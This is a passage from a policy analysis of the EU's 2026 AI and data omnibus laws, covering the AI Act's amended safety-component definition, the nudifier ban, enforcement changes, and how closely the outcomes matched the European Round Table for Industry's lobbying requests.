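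The law also narrows the definition of "safety component", which determines whether AI inside a product is high-risk. A component counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. In a lift, software that stops the doors from closing on someone would qualify, but software that only shortens waiting times would not, unless its failure could hurt someone. The provider determines the component's purpose and could describe it in a way that avoids the first test, but a component whose failure would endanger people or property would still meet the definition.

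Lawmakers added the nudifier ban to the Commission's proposal after a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or that person in sexually explicit activity, unless the person has explicitly consented. A separate ban covers child sexual abuse material.

Providers break these rules if they sell a system intended for such material. They also break them if their general image generator can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and they have not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. These measures might include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, or blocking certain requests. A company that uses an AI system breaks the rules only if its purpose is to make such material.

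The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Since the same date, generative systems that were on sale before August have had to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way. Parliament had wanted that deadline to be 2 November. Newer systems have had to comply since 2 August.

Finally, part of the law centralises enforcement without making it lighter. It gives the AI Office more power over systems built on general-purpose models when the same company or group makes both the system and the model, with some exceptions. The Office can inspect a company's premises and impose daily penalties to force it to cooperate. It can also supervise AI built into very large online platforms and search engines.

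### The data omnibus in December 2026

The data omnibus is much further behind. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Negotiations between Parliament and the Council can begin once Parliament has agreed its own position.

The biggest change is that the Council would keep the GDPR's present definition of personal data, removing the wording that would have added the holder-by-holder test to it. White traces the member states' opposition to February, months before the final position, and the data protection authorities' joint opinion supported them. The Council instead wants rules on pseudonymised (coded) data, backed by technical and legal guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Rudl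 is not fully reassured and suspects that these rules will still make it easier to train AI on people's data.

noyb's complaint about AI training still stands. Under the Council's position, companies could train AI on personal data without consent if they have a legitimate interest, and people could object. The legal basis would remain the GDPR's existing article on lawful processing, with clarifications about AI. The Council also added safeguards for the use of sensitive data in AI training and in biometric verification, such as checking someone's identity from their face. noyb's claim on 12 October that governments had largely accepted the Commission's "massive loopholes" was therefore too sweeping, though it was closer to the truth on AI than on the definition.

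The Council rejected a proposal to make websites obey a cookie choice that users set once in their browser. According to Rudl, this was the one proposal that civil society had welcomed. Germany and France had opposed it, warning that it could hurt European businesses. The Council would instead extend the list of cookies that need no consent to include those needed to provide a service, measure an audience or keep a device secure. After a user had accepted or refused other cookies, a website could not ask again for four months, though Germany thought three was enough.

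The Council also replaced the Commission's single EU entry point for reporting security incidents with one in each member state. Trade secrets were another dispute. In June, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and other countries wanted stronger protection for them, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. Rudl lists protecting business secrets among the main features of the October position.

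None of these changes is final, because Parliament can still ask for the Commission's original wording or for something different. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy. noyb graded the amendments by whether they would strengthen or weaken privacy and found that those from the European People's Party would weaken it most. The ECR and the Patriots also had negative scores, Renew and the Sovereign Nations group had neutral scores, and the Socialists, the Greens and The Left had positive scores.

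noyb set the criteria itself, and a count of amendments does not show how members will vote on a compromise. Still, the ranking suggests a harder negotiation than the one over the AI omnibus. There, the European People's Party, the Socialists, Renew and most of the Greens voted together. On the GDPR, the European People's Party wants to narrow the scope of privacy protection, while the groups to its left are mostly trying to preserve it.

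## How closely did the proposal and the final law match the ERT's requests?

The final law gave the ERT part of the delay it wanted but little of the reform. It did not fully meet any of the ERT's four main requests on the AI Act. The data omnibus is still under negotiation. The Council has moved closer to the ERT's position on incident reporting and further from it on pseudonymised data. Campaign groups have shown that much of the package resembled what technology companies had lobbied for, but they studied mainly American companies and their associations, and the delay has plausible causes other than lobbying.

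### Request by request

The requests for Section B and a stop-the-clock proposal come from the joint statement the ERT signed in March 2026. The other requests come from the ERT's own paper from the same month.

| ERT request | November 2025 proposal | Law or current draft | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24-month postponement of the AI Act's remaining provisions, used for a review | Up to 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 for Annex I systems | The same 16 and 12 months, as fixed dates | Partly met |
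| Standards 12 months before the high-risk rules apply | 6 or 12 months after a Commission decision, with final dates | No link to the standards | Not met |
| Products moved from Section A to Section B | No move | Machinery only | Partly met |
| Stop-the-clock proposal | Delay and other changes in one text | The same | Not met |
| Keep the new approach to pseudonymised data | Included | Council would drop the new definition | Not met so far |
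| Optional records for low-risk data processing | Not granted | Under negotiation | Not met so far |
| Narrower right to a copy of one's data | Refusal or a fee if a person abuses the right | Under negotiation | Partly met so far |
| Voluntary data sharing between businesses | Sharing stays compulsory | Under negotiation | Not met so far |
| Refusal to share trade secrets without notifying an authority | New ground for refusal, but notification stays | Protecting secrets is a main feature of the Council's position | Partly met so far |
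| One entry point for incident reports in each member state | One for the whole EU | Council wants one in each member state | Met so far |

"Met" means only that the text contains what the ERT asked for. The ERT published its paper more than three months after the proposal, so any match in the November column cannot be a response to that paper.

The request for a postponement is the hardest to judge. The ERT asked for 24 months, and companies got 16 for Annex III systems and 12 for Annex I systems. But the ERT wanted all the remaining provisions postponed, and most of them started to apply on schedule in August 2026. It also did not get the revised framework it had asked for. The Commission has separately announced a "digital fitness check" of EU digital law. The AI Act's deadlines do not depend on the outcome, but the European AI Forum, an industry group, hopes the check will lead to further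 changes.

The joint statement's request was met for only one of the twelve entries in Section A, machinery, but that was one of the three kinds of product the statement had singled out. CECIMO, which represents makers of manufacturing equipment, got what it had asked for. MedTech Europe, the radio equipment makers and Philips, whose chief executive co-chairs the ERT's digital committee, did not.

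Even for machinery, the relief may be small. The European Union's regulation requires the Commission to write the AI Act's high-risk requirements into machinery law, along with the duties on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. The maker of an AI-guided press will deal mainly with one law instead of two, but could end up doing much the same work.

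In its own paper, the ERT asked only for a smoother fit between the AI Act and product law, and it had more success with that request. The Commission must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how manufacturers can build AI checks into their existing risk and quality systems, and it must specify by 2 August 2027 which overlapping duties it will limit. The ERT also wanted guidance on the term "safety component", and lawmakers went further by narrowing the definition.

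The stop-the-clock request failed, though the AI omnibus took effect just before the old deadline anyway.

On pseudonymised data, the ERT was defending a change the Commission had already proposed, so the Council's position would be a loss for the ERT. The proposal apparently did not grant the ERT's record-keeping request, since the ERT was still asking for that change in its March 2026 paper.

The Commission's proposal on the right of access came closer to the ERT's request. It would let a company refuse a request or charge for it if the person was abusing the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". This might well cover an employee collecting evidence for a dismissal case, though the company would have to show reasonable grounds for calling the request excessive. The ERT had asked for a more explicit definition.

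On trade secrets, the ERT acknowledged that the proposal would also let companies withhold data on cybersecurity grounds. It complained that companies would have to prove a high risk in exceptional circumstances, a test it considered "effectively unachievable", and would still have to notify an authority in each case.

### The standards request, worked out in dates

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027. To give companies the 12 months the ERT wanted, the standards had to be ready by 2 December 2026. One standard was ready at the last official count, in October.

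That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, the internal procedures a provider uses to keep its AI systems in line with the Act. The standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal with effect from 14 October. For companies, the citation matters most, which is probably why the European Parliament's research service dates the standard to October.

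Companies have thirteen and a half months from the citation of EN 18286 to apply it before the Annex III rules start. For that standard, this satisfies the ERT's request. But a company selling a recruitment program must also assess the program's risks and show that it is robust, and it needs other standards for those tasks.

Parliament's researchers listed all the others as still in development on 21 October. The draft on risk management was open for public comment in Germany until 11 November, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a page from DIN, the German standards institute. Three weeks would have been very little time to address the comments, publish the standard and have the Commission cite it.

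Some lists give much larger numbers. A fact sheet on Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists 18 published standards and 35 in development for the responsible European committee. These totals cover all the committee's work. The published documents it highlights include three technical reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, and only EN 18286 has the AI Act in its title.

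The standards bodies had already tried to speed up. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure under which a draft that passes the public enquiry can skip the final vote. Comments from the enquiry are then deferred to the next edition. At the announcement on 23 October 2025, the standards bodies expected the enquiry on EN 18286 to open within weeks, so even the faster route took roughly eleven months from the enquiry to the citation.

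If the risk management standard takes as long, counting from the start of the German enquiry in September 2026, the Commission would cite it around August 2027. Companies with Annex III systems would have less than four months to apply it, while those with Annex I systems would have about a year. Under the ERT's rule, the Annex III date would have moved to about August 2028, eight months later than in the law. This estimate is based on only one earlier case, and the remaining standards could be faster or slower.

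### The campaign groups' comparison

*How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group that monitors lobbying, compares the Commission's proposals article by article with lobby papers, letters and replies to the Commission's call for evidence to trace the package's origins. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) reports that this comparison found close matches for seven of eight major changes. The eighth is presumably the loosening of rules on fully automated decisions, where the two groups thought insurers' lobbying had been decisive.

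The companies they quote are Google, Microsoft and Meta. The associations include CCIA and Dot Europe, which both lobby for large technology companies, and DIGITALEUROPE. They do not mention the ERT.

Some matches are close. Google had asked the EU to let developers of any AI system or general-purpose model use sensitive data to correct bias, which the AI Act allowed only for high-risk systems. The Commission proposed this change, and the final law allows such use only where strictly necessary and with safeguards such as deleting the data afterwards.

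Other requests match the proposal less closely. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse a request for personal data if answering it took disproportionate effort. The Commission instead proposed a test based on the person's motive, a change the German government had also lobbied for. On the AI Act, DIGITALEUROPE wanted the high-risk rules to start at least 12 months after the standards came out. The Commission proposed six months for Annex III systems and set a final date. DIGITALEUROPE also wanted to abolish registration of AI systems, but the Commission proposed dropping it only for systems whose providers judged them not to be high-risk. Parliament and the Council then restored registration for those systems in a lighter form.

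The comparison is good evidence that the Commission moved toward what the industry wanted. It is weaker evidence that lobbying caused the move, because the two groups looked for requests that had succeeded and did not count those that had failed. A lobby that asks for enough changes will find some of them in a package this broad. The ERT would also look very successful if the table above left out the rows marked "not met".

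The ERT's clearest link to these companies is DIGITALEUROPE, which coordinated the joint statement and has all the largest technology companies as members. DIGITALEUROPE had asked for the 12-month interval in its reply to the Commission's call for evidence, months before the ERT's paper. Using personal data to train AI was a top priority for the American companies, according to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, but the ERT made no request about the proposed article on that. The ERT devoted far more of its paper to what manufacturers must share under the Data Act.

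Corporate Europe Observatory's separate 2025 article counted the ERT's high-level Commission meetings, but the count doesn't show whether those meetings covered the AI Act's deadlines.

### Other explanations for the delay

The late standards are the simplest explanation. They gave the Commission a real problem whether or not anyone lobbied it.

But the missing standards do not explain everything in the proposal. The Commission could have written common specifications itself, or delayed only the requirements that lacked a standard. Dropping the registration duty had nothing to do with standards.

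Governments had their own reasons, since many were late in appointing the authorities that would enforce the Act. In written comments that the Council of the EU (2026) collected from 21 member states in February, Ireland supported looking further at a German suggestion to extend the deadline for setting up national supervision, or to allow a standstill period before infringement proceedings. Ireland also preferred fixed dates for the high-risk rules because they would give everyone legal certainty. Parliament chose fixed dates the following month. This was the largest change to the delay during the negotiations, and it went against the ERT, which wanted the rules to wait for the standards.

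Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also say that technology companies spent a year campaigning for the delay, with the Trump administration's backing. American pressure may well have made the Commission keener to act. However, the documents the two groups compare come from companies and associations, so the comparison cannot show how much the US government's wishes mattered.

So many organisations had asked for roughly the same thing that the proposal's text is not enough to tell which of them the Commission listened to. CCIA, DIGITALEUROPE, Meta and the chief executives who signed the July 2025 letter had asked for a delay or a pause before the Commission proposed one. BusinessEurope saw its members' long-standing demands in the package. Daniel Abbou, president of the European AI Forum, also called the longer deadlines a response to a long-standing demand, and the forum noted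 that the proposal reflected several requests from the German AI Association.

The ERT's March paper can have affected only the later negotiations. It was out by 12 March, when the joint statement linked to it, and Parliament's committees voted on their position on 18 March. Even if the paper was published on 1 March, the ERT had only two and a half weeks to change members' minds before that vote, though it could still lobby both institutions until the deal in May.

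Between the proposal and the final law, the treatment of machinery moved closer to the ERT's requests, while the dates for the high-risk rules did not. Parliament and the Council added a change to machinery law that was not in the Commission's proposal. But machine builders had their own associations working on this, and DIGITALEUROPE had raised their difficulties in February.

### The complaint that the law only bought time

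On 16 February, DIGITALEUROPE (2026) called the delay urgent but warned lawmakers against giving up structural reform in the rush to adopt it. It feared that the EU would lock "unresolved flaws" into the AI Act for years. The ERT similarly wrote that the proposal might not make the Act fit well enough with other EU laws.

This criticism is largely correct for Annex III systems, since the core requirements have not changed. That is a fault only if the requirements were too strict, and the groups that opposed reopening the Act thought they were not.

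The criticism is less fair for Annex I systems, because lawmakers did change the definition of a safety component and the treatment of machinery. But the maker of a hospital scanner may not learn until August 2027, a year before the rules apply, which of its duties under the AI Act the Commission will limit. If that decision or the standards are delayed again, companies will have much the same case for another postponement as they had in 2025.

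Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl call delay a familiar lobbying tactic and expect the industry to use the extra time to weaken the Act further. The ERT's paper partly supports this expectation, because the ERT wanted a 24-month delay so that the EU could revise the Act before the rest of it applied.
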